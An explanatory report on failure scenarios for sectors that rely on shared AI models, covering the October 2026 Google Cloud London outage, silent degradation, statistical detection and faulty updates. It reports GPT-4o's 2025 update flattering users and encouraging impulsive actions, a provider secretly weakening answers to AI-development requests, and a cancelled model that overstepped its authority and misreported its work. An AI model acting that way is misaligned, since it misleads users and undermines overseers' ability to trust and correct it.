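# Failure scenarios for sectors that depend on AI, beyond a clean service outage

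## What a clean outage tests, and what it leaves out

Banks, hospitals and public agencies now run parts of their work on large AI models, programs trained on huge amounts of data to do tasks such as answering questions, summarising documents and writing code. Very few of these organisations build their own model, and many rent from the same few companies. An AI-dependent sector is a group of organisations whose essential services rely on models in this way. Planning for failures in such a sector borrows heavily from older work on computer and cloud outages. That work mostly deals with clean outages, in which the service stops completely and visibly, stays down for a limited time and returns unchanged. A shared model can also keep answering while its answers get worse, or become unavailable for reasons that no engineer can fix.

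### How an organisation reaches a model

A hospital might use a model to summarise patients' notes. Its records software sends the text over the internet to a provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. The provider's servers run the model on the text and return a summary. Those servers stand in a data centre, which often belongs to a cloud company such as Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services (AWS) that rents out computing power, storage and networks. Some customers buy the model from the cloud company itself, while others get it inside a software vendor's product and may not know whose model it is. A fault at any of these layers can look the same from the ward, where the summary is either missing or wrong.

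Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England committee that looks for risks to the whole UK financial system (the Financial Policy Committee), said in the speech *Operational resilience in a rapidly changing world* that financial firms generally rely on outside suppliers for AI, particularly for the most complex and powerful models. In *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage*, the adviser Mark Neely (2026) points out that a business that builds credit decisions or claims handling on someone else's model still answers to its customers and its regulator for a dependency it cannot supervise.

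### Ways to rehearse a failure

In a discussion exercise, or tabletop, managers talk through what they would do as a scenario unfolds. The organisers introduce injects, which are events or pieces of information such as a mock error message, a notice from the supplier or a call from a journalist. Nobody switches anything off, so a tabletop is cheap. It is a fair test of decisions, contact lists and lines of authority, but it cannot show whether the backup starts. Testing that requires a live exercise, in which staff cut off a system or move real work onto the backup and measure what happens.

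In a supervisory stress test, a regulator sets one scenario for many firms, collects their results and looks at the total. The familiar version tests whether banks hold enough capital to survive a recession. Oakes also describes a newer kind, the Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario, which examines how banks and other financial firms behave under stress and how their reactions might amplify the shock.

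A failure scenario needs a threshold that separates tolerable disruption from failure. UK financial regulators use the impact tolerance, which is the longest or worst disruption of an essential service that an organisation or regulator will accept. Oakes explains that firms must stay within their tolerances even under "severe but plausible" disruption, meaning a scenario harsh enough to test the plan and credible enough to plan for. A tolerance of, say, four hours works well when card payments have stopped, but it is much less useful for a service that runs all day and gets one answer in twenty wrong.

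A firm usually stays within its tolerance by using a fallback when its normal model or system is unavailable. The fallback can be another model, simpler software or manual work. The British digital bank Monzo has built an unusually complete one, a separate backup bank on Google Cloud called Monzo Stand-in. The main bank runs over 3,000 services on AWS, according to AWS's *Monzo case study*, and Stand-in has 18. Customers using Stand-in can still pay, send and receive transfers, and see their balance, but most other functions are unavailable until the main bank recovers.

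### The London outage of 20 October 2026

Google Cloud's London region has three zones, which are supposed to fail separately. In its incident report of 4 November, Google Cloud (2026) attributes the loss of one zone, europe-west2-b, to a repair job and a badly placed sensor.

The site normally draws on two mains feeds, A and B, with batteries and diesel generators as backup. A load test on 14 October had revealed problems, so engineers opened the circuit breaker on feed B for repairs and left feed A to carry the whole load. At 06:53 UK time on 20 October, an underground cable fault outside the site cut feed A. The batteries took over with about five minutes of charge, during which an automatic controller should have started the generators. But its sensors were on the supply side of the open breaker and still detected voltage on feed B, so the controller treated the supply as healthy and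 sent no start signal. A standby controller used the same logic and sensors, and it sent no signal either. Staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the system blocked them, also because of the voltage reading on feed B.

After that the day went as follows, in UK time:

- 07:00: the batteries ran out and the zone's servers, storage and network equipment lost power.
- 07:04: automated monitoring alerted Google's engineers.
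- 07:09: software began moving work to the two neighbouring zones, which soon ran short of capacity themselves.
- 08:20: power returned to the data halls.
- 08:50: storage devices that had shut down abruptly began their recovery. Engineers held back the services that depended on them, so as not to make the damage worse.
- 11:45: with the storage checked, engineers began letting traffic back in gradually.
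- 13:08: 99.5% of virtual machines, the rented computers on which customers run their software, were working.

Google puts the main disruption at 6 hours and 8 minutes. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*, published before the report, gave roughly eight hours. Both figures are defensible because some services took much longer to recover than others. Google posted its closing notice at 15:03, but a few customer databases did not come back until 19:00. Neely reports that Revolut was still partly degraded at 5pm.

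Revolut, a digital bank, is the clearest case among the firms affected. Its spokesperson blamed the Google outage in a statement to the BBC, relayed by IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026). Portfolio's *Elestek a bankok, azonnal magyarázatot követelnek a Google-től* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the bank's roughly 13 million UK customers lost functions including login, card payments and cash withdrawals. Lloyds and HSBC confirmed that their customers had trouble, according to an AFP report published in Khaleej Times as *UK power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupts Revolut banking* (2026). Neither bank named Google in the statements AFP quoted, though HSBC mentioned a situation "also affecting other organisations". The evidence for other banks is weaker. King (2026), in *Google Cloud outage causes disruption across UK banks*, adds Barclays to the banks whose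 customers reported problems, and CNA's *Google Cloud services down in UK; banks and public sector report issues* mentions login trouble at ING Germany, which the bank attributed only to a technical issue. Google's report names no customers.

Outside banking, the video system for remote court hearings in England and Wales failed for the whole morning, IBTimes UK reports, citing *The Guardian*. An earlier version of Google's report, from 27 October, also listed Vertex AI Prediction, the service that runs customers' models, among the affected products. Revolut uses Google Cloud for both its basic systems and its AI tools against fraud, according to OKdiario's *Un fallo de energía en Londres interrumpió Revolut durante horas*. One building can therefore hold both a bank's ordinary software and its AI, though this is not evidence that Revolut's fraud tools failed that day.

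### Why this kind of failure is easy to rehearse

It was obvious that something was wrong. Shortly after 08:00, one outage tracker already had more than 1,500 reports about Revolut, according to IBTimes UK. The earliest update listed on Google's status page, *Multiple services are experiencing issues in the europe-west2 region* (2026), came at 09:35, two and a half hours after the servers lost power, and by then customers hardly needed it. Exercise organisers can reproduce this by telling participants, in a single inject, that the service is down.

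Even an obvious outage may have hidden effects. On 12 and 13 November, a failure at Microsoft took down email, the AI assistant Copilot and other services for most of a day. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) cites a count of 74 countries and territories. A German hotel had a swimming pool chlorine monitor that sent its alerts by email. The monitoring system malfunctioned during the outage, staff received no warning, and 15 guests suffered chlorine poisoning (TechRadar, *Microsoft 365 outage led to chlorine gas poisoning of 15 hotel guests*). Participants in a tabletop exercise that opens with "email is down" would find that dependency only if one of them knew about the pool's alerts.

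The cause in London was also technical, and people could say so early. The budgeting app Emma told its users that morning it was dealing with "a technical outage, not a security issue", according to The Indian Express' *Google Cloud outage triggers service disruptions across UK banks and websites* (2026). When a power cut causes an outage, engineers are responsible for the repair and can estimate how long it will take. They can do much less when the cause is a court order or an empty bank account, and a quick restart can be a mistake if an intruder may still be inside the system.

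Moving work elsewhere helped, at least in principle. By 10:24 Google was advising affected customers to shift to another zone or region if they could. A firm with a working copy on another company's cloud would not have needed the advice, provided the copy was really separate. Scott Dawson, chief executive of the payments firm DECTA UK, asked in ITPro how many banks know whether their backup supplier uses the same Google infrastructure as their main one. In the Microsoft failure, redirecting traffic spread the problem. A software defect dating from July overwhelmed servers under heavy load, the system sent their traffic to healthy servers, and the extra load set off the same defect there. TechRadar reports that at the worst point 80% of the available servers had stopped responding.

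Last, customers could trust the restored service. After power returned, Google spent more than three hours recovering and checking storage, and Revolut said that money and data had been safe throughout. A bank can check a balance against its records. Microsoft's recovery was harder. Restored servers failed again under the backlog of requests, and rolling back to a recent version did not help because that version also had the defect. A model is harder to check than a bank balance. The service may return with the same name and speed but give different answers, and a customer who kept no record of the old answers has nothing to compare them with.

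Outages also appeal to scenario designers because they leave public records. According to a separate incident report (Google Cloud, 2026), a three-millisecond voltage drop at a Dutch site in July 2026 led to an interruption of 14 hours and 55 minutes in three specialised services. Designers must fix the duration of an outage exercise, its main severity setting, in advance, and they can use such records to check how long past outages lasted.

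Eight other failures break these assumptions in different places. The entries describe a typical case of each, and they are judgements, not measurements.

| Failure | Visible at once? | Speed of onset | Does switching provider help? | Can it be undone? | Who learns of it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent degradation | No | Hours to months | Yes, once someone has noticed | The model, usually; decisions based on bad output, often not | Customers who test the output regularly |
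| Faulty update | Crashes, yes; subtle errors, no | Minutes to days, as the update spreads | Yes, if another model is ready | Usually, if the provider can restore the old version | Customers whose software breaks, or the provider |
| Compromised model | No | Tampering long before the harm; the harm may be sudden | Yes, unless both models share the tampered part | Only with a clean copy; leaked data stays leaked | The attacker, then security staff or researchers |
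| Withdrawn access | Yes, to those cut off | Hours to months, depending on notice | Yes, unless the same order binds other providers | By a court, a government or a new contract, not by engineers | The provider and the authority behind the order |
| Insolvency | Only late | Months of decline, then a sudden stop | Yes, if there is time to move | Rarely, unless a buyer takes over | The provider's managers and lenders |
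| Rationed capacity | Partly: slow or refused requests | Minutes to weeks | Less and less as others switch too | Yes, when demand falls or capacity grows | Low-priority customers |
| Many agents misbehaving together | Often not, since single actions look normal | Seconds to hours | Only after someone stops the running agents | In part; some payments and deletions are final | Outsiders on the receiving end |
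| AI failure during another crisis | Often hidden behind the crisis | Depends on the crisis | Less, with staff and spare capacity already busy | More slowly than usual | Crisis teams, who may blame the first problem |

(An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, where a plain model only produces text for a person to read.)

### Correlated failure

On the morning of the London outage, OKdiario's writer could not pay with Revolut in a bar and used a card from another bank instead. That works as long as the other bank's service is running. A correlated failure disrupts many organisations at once through a shared cause, which removes the alternatives that make a single failure bearable.

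Some simple statistics show how much this matters. Suppose that N organisations each fail with probability p in a given year, and let r be the correlation between any two of them: 0 if their failures are unrelated, 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of failures is Np, whatever the value of r. The variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from that average, is

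N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r]

Each of the N organisations contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, plus r p(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 others it pairs with. In a large sector, the pairings far outnumber the organisations, so they account for most of the variance even when r is small.

With N = 100 and p = 0.02, the expected number of failures is 2. If r = 0, the variance is 1.96 and the standard deviation is 1.4, so most years have between zero and four failures. At r = 0.1, the standard deviation is 4.6. At r = 0.5, the bracketed term is 50.5, the variance is about 99, and the standard deviation is about 10, five times the expected number of failures.

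A standard deviation does not show what a bad year looks like, and different patterns of failure can give the same r. Suppose each year has an even chance of being one in which the hundred organisations fail independently, or one in which they all fail together or not at all, with a 2% chance that they all fail. This gives an r of 0.5, and the whole sector fails about once in a hundred years. If failures were always independent, the chance of ten or more in one year would be about 1 in 29,000. The correlated sector also has no failures in about 56% of years, compared with 13% under independence, so its record looks reassuring for longer.

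The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, but a firm that tests its own plan, however well, learns something about its own p and almost nothing about r. The London incident helps show where r comes from. Neiss (2026), in *Google Cloud*, concludes from the two controllers that identical logic can bring down components meant to back each other up. Google's report also describes its Apigee X service, which keeps three copies of its data in three zones so that it can survive the loss of one. A scheduling error had put two of the copies in the zone that lost power, and the service returned errors for over seven hours.

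The same thing happens between organisations that rent from the same suppliers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told AFP in the report Khaleej Times carried that only three cloud companies can handle UK businesses' data at scale. He expects the AI boom to deepen the reliance on them. Two banks that use different AI providers may still depend on the same data centre.

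## Silent degradation of a model that many organisations share

Silent degradation is a fall in the quality of a model's output while the service still appears to work normally. A customer's software sends a request and gets an answer of normal length, in normal time, with a status code that means success, but the answer is worse than it would have been the week before. When hundreds of organisations rent the same model, they all get worse answers in the same weeks, and each sees only its own small share of them.

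### How answers get worse without an error message

A popular model runs on many servers, often with several kinds of chip, and the provider keeps changing the software around it. Providers configure groups of servers for different jobs, and the software that distributes requests can send a request to the wrong group, where a server still answers it. Faulty arithmetic can also make answers worse. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing among the most likely. If a rounding fault removes the best candidate, the model picks another and continues to write fluently.

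Attempts to save money or time can also degrade a model. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, often many billions of them. Storing them with fewer digits makes the model cheaper to run and usually only slightly less accurate, though the loss can be larger on particular tasks. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a provider can shorten this reasoning.

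An availability monitor doesn't detect this degradation. It sends a short request every minute or so and records whether a reply came, how fast, and with what status code, but nobody reads the reply. Such a monitor would have caught the London outage at once. Compressed weights or reduced reasoning, however, may even improve its readings, because the answers arrive sooner.

### Three overlapping faults in 2025

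Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, had three such faults at the same time in August and September 2025. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes them in unusual detail.

On 5 August Anthropic's routing software began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users who had reached a wrong server were also likely to return to it with their next message. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during this period. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who rented the same model through other companies'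 clouds. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

On 25 August a wrong setting on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, began to corrupt the output of three models. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The remaining fault had a longer history. Anthropic's models calculate probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that turns engineers' code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32 bits for speed. Different steps then gave different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out of the list of candidates. Anthropic noticed the symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code, believed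 they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper fault. A shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault's behaviour changed when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5, found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it, and could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

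Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from ordinary feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month, about three weeks after the misrouting began. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. The company's own tests of model quality were too noisy, and they missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic closed the incident on its status page (*Model output quality*, 2025) on 17 September, six weeks after the first misrouted request. It promised to run quality tests continuously on the live servers, where a routing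 fault could show up.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, users again reported that Claude had got worse, and again there were three causes. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, all three were in the software around the model. They affected Claude Code and two related products, but not businesses that called the model directly. Staying on one fixed version of the model would not have helped, because the model itself had not changed.

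In March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses made the program look frozen. It announced this in the product, so the change was not strictly silent, but most users kept the new default and many complained that the tool seemed less intelligent. Later that month Anthropic made a change meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software clear the model's old reasoning at every turn instead of just once, so the model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments inside the company made it harder to reproduce. In April an instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing. A 3% drop on one evaluation showed up only when Anthropic ran a broader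 set after the complaints.

| Fault | Dates | Days until fix or reversal | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to wrong servers | 5 Aug – 4 Sep 2025 | 30 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 Aug – 2 Sep 2025 | 8 | Three models; share not published |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 Aug – 4 Sep 2025 (Haiku 3.5), 12 Sep (Opus 3) | 9 to 18 | Share not published |
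| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 Mar – 7 Apr 2026 | 34 | Users who kept the default |
| Repeated loss of earlier reasoning | 26 Mar – 10 Apr 2026 | 15 | Sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Instruction to shorten answers | 16 – 20 Apr 2026 | 4 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

One customer found measurable signs of the decline without grading any answers. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files, which contained 234,760 recorded actions (InfoQ, 2026). She found that the tool had shifted from reading the code first towards editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match closely. A firm that keeps its logs can run a similar analysis.

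### When the provider weakens answers on purpose

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that intentionally degraded the model for one narrow kind of request, although its April account had said "We never intentionally degrade our models." *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage from the original system card, the technical document that accompanies a model. When the system detected a request to help develop frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, it would make the model less effective by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings. These limits would "not be visible to the user", whereas requests about cybersecurity or biology went openly to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

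Researchers protested, and Anthropic gave way within two days. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes its apology. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a longer statement, in which the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because outsiders can probe it, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) confirms that the first version of the safeguard involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Anthropic now sends flagged requests to an Opus model and notifies the user, or, for businesses that call the model directly, refuses the request and gives a reason.

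So the claim that Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user is well supported, but only for those first days and that narrow category. Anthropic had published the policy, though it did not tell users when the policy applied to them. The target was AI development, and there is no sign in these accounts that banks or hospitals got worse answers. Still, a filter of this kind can misfire, and as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out, users cannot report a false alarm that they cannot see. (Tampering by outsiders is a separate failure, with its own section below.)

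### Using a second model as a check

An organisation that doubts its model can ask another company's model the same question and compare the answers. This comparison can reveal an error only if the two models don't make the same mistake.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this using multiple-choice answers from 349 models on 12,032 questions from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and from 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford. Because two good models agree mostly because both are right, the study took only the questions that both models in a pair had got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly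 have more options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, the study's regression implies agreement of about 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, while a shared company adds only 2 percentage points. Accuracy has a weaker effect on the Hugging Face data, where the same calculation gives 45% and a shared company or underlying architecture adds 7 or 8 points. According to Kim and colleagues, Goel and others (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that includes the probabilities a model assigns to each answer.

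*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong, sometimes with the same wrong answer. The results in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) are more discouraging. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

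Comparing two models' answers exposes a shared failure only when their wrong answers differ. If the models agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the comparison reveals the other 40%; at 87% agreement, it reveals 13%. These figures are for exam questions, and may differ for free text such as patient summaries. In the part of Kim and colleagues' study closest to office work, 20 models rated how well a CV fitted a job description, across 1,800 pairings. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. Some of that correlation may be an artefact, since one person's odd rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction.

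Using a second model to grade the first has a related weakness. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. Degradation makes a model less accurate, so an automated grader could hide part of the decline.

A second model is more useful as an alarm. A fault in one provider's servers should not affect another's, so if a bank's two models normally disagree on 6% of cases, the bank should investigate a rise to 9%, even if it trusts neither model as a judge. The bank can't tell from that figure alone which model has changed. The alarm should detect corrupted output better than reduced reasoning effort, which probably does most harm on hard questions that the second model also gets wrong.

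Similar models can also leave a customer without alternatives. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. This comparison overstates the effect of similar models, since even independent and careful employers would turn down many of the same weak candidates. But it shows that firms' use of different models may do little to help someone whom one model has misjudged.

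### How many checks it takes

Suppose a bank's model normally gets 2% of its answers wrong and a fault doubles this to 4%. Staff check a random sample of outputs from before the fault and another from after it, and label each one right or wrong. The number of labelled outputs needed in each sample is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one. The 1.96 holds the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, the square is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.058 and the denominator is 0.0004, so n is about 1,140. At five minutes a check, each sample takes 95 hours of work.

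A firm that checks 120 outputs in each period should expect about two errors before the fault and five after it, and random variation often produces a gap that size. By the same approximation, the firm has about a 15% chance of detecting the change. The error rate would have to reach nearly 11% for that chance to rise to 80%.

If ten firms pool their checks, they have 1,200 in each period and an 82% chance of detecting a fault that none of them could reliably detect alone. To do this, they must count errors in the same way and be willing to show each other their mistakes. The fault must also have reached all ten. If it reached only five, the pooled error rate would rise from 2% to 3%, and they would need about 3,820 checks in each period to detect it.

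### Test sets and sequential monitoring

A firm can cut the labour by regularly running a test set, a fixed set of questions with known answers, because someone has to work out the right answers only once. A test set also needs fewer questions, because each result is compared with the earlier result for the same question, and only changes carry information. If 2% of the questions go from right to wrong and none goes the other way, about 390 questions give the same 80% chance. But answers vary from run to run even when nothing is broken. If 3% turn wrong and 1% turn right, the number rises to about 780.

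A test set can detect only the faults that affect its own requests. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, as in early August 2025, about four of 500 test questions would have gone to the wrong servers. A program that opens a new session for each question would never have triggered the 2026 bug, which occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour, and questions about insurance claims would not have set off Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Test sets also become outdated as the firm's customers, products and rules change, and if the questions leak, a later model may have learned the answers.

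Sequential monitoring checks real work and updates a running score after every check, so nobody has to wait for a full sample. With one common method, the cumulative sum chart, the bank above would start the score at zero, add 34 points for each wrong answer and subtract one for each right answer, never letting the score fall below zero. It would investigate when the score passed 175. The weights come from the two error rates. A wrong answer is twice as likely at a 4% error rate as at 2%, whereas a right answer is only about 2% less likely, so it takes about 34 right answers to offset the evidence from one wrong answer.

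With these settings, the alarm comes on average about 350 checks after the error rate doubles, and a false alarm comes roughly once in 6,000 checks. A firm that checks 120 outputs a month would wait almost three months for the alarm. Ten such firms pooling their checks on one chart would wait about nine days, but would get a false alarm about every five months.

The chart needs a trustworthy baseline. A firm that measured its 2% baseline when the model was already degraded will compare later results with faulty ones, and if it keeps updating the baseline, a slow decline can go undetected. A change in the work can trigger an alarm even when the model is unchanged, for example if a storm brings in a thousand unusual insurance claims. Labels may also come late, as when a bank learns whether a loan decision was sound months or years afterwards. An average can also hide a fault that is severe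 for a few people. If 5% of a hospital's patients have notes in a second language, and the error rate for those notes jumps from 2% to 22%, the overall rate rises by only one percentage point.

### Severity settings

The designer of a silent degradation exercise has to choose the error rate, which cases go wrong, the share of users affected, and the number of days until discovery.

Past incidents give the least guidance on what error rate to use in the exercise. Neither of Anthropic's accounts gives the proportion of affected answers that were wrong, and the nearest published figure is a 3% drop on one evaluation. A doubling from 2% to 4% is a reasonable starting point, because most firms could not detect it on their own. At 20%, staff would probably notice within a day or two, and the exercise would become much like one for a clean outage.

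Randomly scattered errors are the mildest assumption for a scenario. At the same average rate, errors do more harm if they all affect one group of patients or all favour approving loans. Real faults often depend on a technical detail that means nothing to the customer, such as whether a session has been idle for an hour. In a case-handling tool, such a fault would affect staff who reopen a file after lunch.

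A scenario needs separate figures for the share of requests affected and the share of users affected. In 2025, no more than 16% of requests were misrouted at any time, yet about 30% of Claude Code users got at least one bad answer. The share also differed greatly between cloud services, so a sector-wide exercise could give the fault to some firms but not others. The firms would then give conflicting accounts when a supervisor asked what was happening.

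The six faults in the table suggest that discovery takes 4 to 34 days. That is probably too optimistic for most sectors, because the table contains only faults that somebody found, and Claude Code's users are programmers, who quickly see when code does not run and complain about it in public. A clerk reading summaries of documents that nobody else will open has much less chance of noticing a fault. Delay matters because the damage accumulates. If a bank makes 10,000 decisions a day with the model's help, two extra errors per hundred decisions add up to 6,000 more wrong decisions over 30 days. Once the fault is known, someone has to find them among 300,000.

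## Faulty model updates

A faulty update is a change that a supplier makes on purpose, expecting an improvement, and that harms the customers who receive it. The routing and compiler faults of 2025 crept in through infrastructure work, but an update has a release date and somebody approved it. (Updates that an attacker has tampered with come in the next section.)

### From one release to thousands of customers

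When a provider replaces a rented AI model on its own servers, customers' next requests go to the new version without the customers installing anything. Ordinary software, by contrast, runs on customers' own machines, which download a new version when the supplier offers one. A new model can also reach users through other companies' products. Variants of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, went into Microsoft 365 Copilot, the programming tool GitHub Copilot and Microsoft's developer platform Foundry, according to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*. A town hall that uses Microsoft's office software can therefore get a new OpenAI model without a contract with OpenAI.

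The supplier can catch a bad change by testing it before release. It can then stage the release, giving the change to a small share of users and widening that share if nothing goes wrong. Customers can run an acceptance test, trying the new version on their own work before they switch. If all these steps miss the problem, the supplier can still roll back to the previous version.

### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

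On 19 July 2024, a small file from the US security company CrowdStrike made more than 8 million Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's security program, the Falcon sensor, runs on customers' computers. New versions go through long testing, including a Microsoft certification programme. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small data files that define the suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for. It sends them quickly because attackers change their methods quickly, and it did not put each file through the same tests as the sensor.

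CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) attributes the fault to a miscount. In February 2024 the company added a way to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. Its definition listed 21 pieces of information for the sensor to compare, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because the rules accepted any value in position 21, so the sensor never read it. On 19 July the company sent two new rules, one of which required a particular value in that position. The sensor tried to read the missing item, read memory past the end of the list, and crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed too.

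The tests missed the fault because all 12 automated test cases, and the rule that engineers used for a stress test, accepted any value in position 21. A separate program called the validator checked each new file before release, but it used the faulty definition and also counted 21 values. CrowdStrike said in its preliminary review, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, that it had released the new rules based on the March test, its trust in the validator, and the success of earlier files. It did not try the rules on a small group of customers first.

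Repair was slow because the sensor's driver loads early when a computer starts, to catch malware that also starts early. A computer with the bad file could crash again before it could fetch a corrected one, so technicians had to repair many machines by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July, compared with the week before, and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include sensors that never crashed, so recovery among the crashed machines was slower than they suggest.

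CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages, with a waiting period before each wider group, and customers can choose when and where to install them.

### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced people's anger and doubts. One Reddit user said that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

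Developers train a model partly by rating its answers and adjusting it to produce more like the highly rated ones. For this update, OpenAI added a rating based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main rating, which had been limiting flattery.

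The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests of subjects such as maths, coding and chat. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

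A/B tests are poor at catching faults that users like. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study from March 2026 in which 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right. This would also be a problem in a bank, where an analyst who asks a model to criticise a loan proposal may be pleased to hear that it has no flaws.

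OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could tell something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), free users got the old version back first and paying users got it later on Tuesday.

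OpenAI did not actively announce the update because it expected users to notice little difference, and its release notes did not describe the changes in enough detail. A firm whose staff suddenly found ChatGPT too agreeable would have had trouble tracing this to the update.

### Updates in 2026

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when other measurements looked good. In September 2026 it abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade of its most powerful model, before release because testing showed that it frequently ignored instructions (AFP report in The Korea Times, *OpenAI launches cheaper AI model, after scrapping one deemed unsafe*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but did not stay within its authority or report its work to users well enough (quoted in Business Today, *OpenAI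 cancels new AI model launch last minute over safety concerns*).

A month later OpenAI released an update that its own tests had shown to be worse in some respects. On 29 October the company changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free plan and cheap Go plan, to make answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae, which read OpenAI's safety document, reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures. Answers on HealthBench, a set of health questions, became about 12% shorter, and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100 overall and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions.

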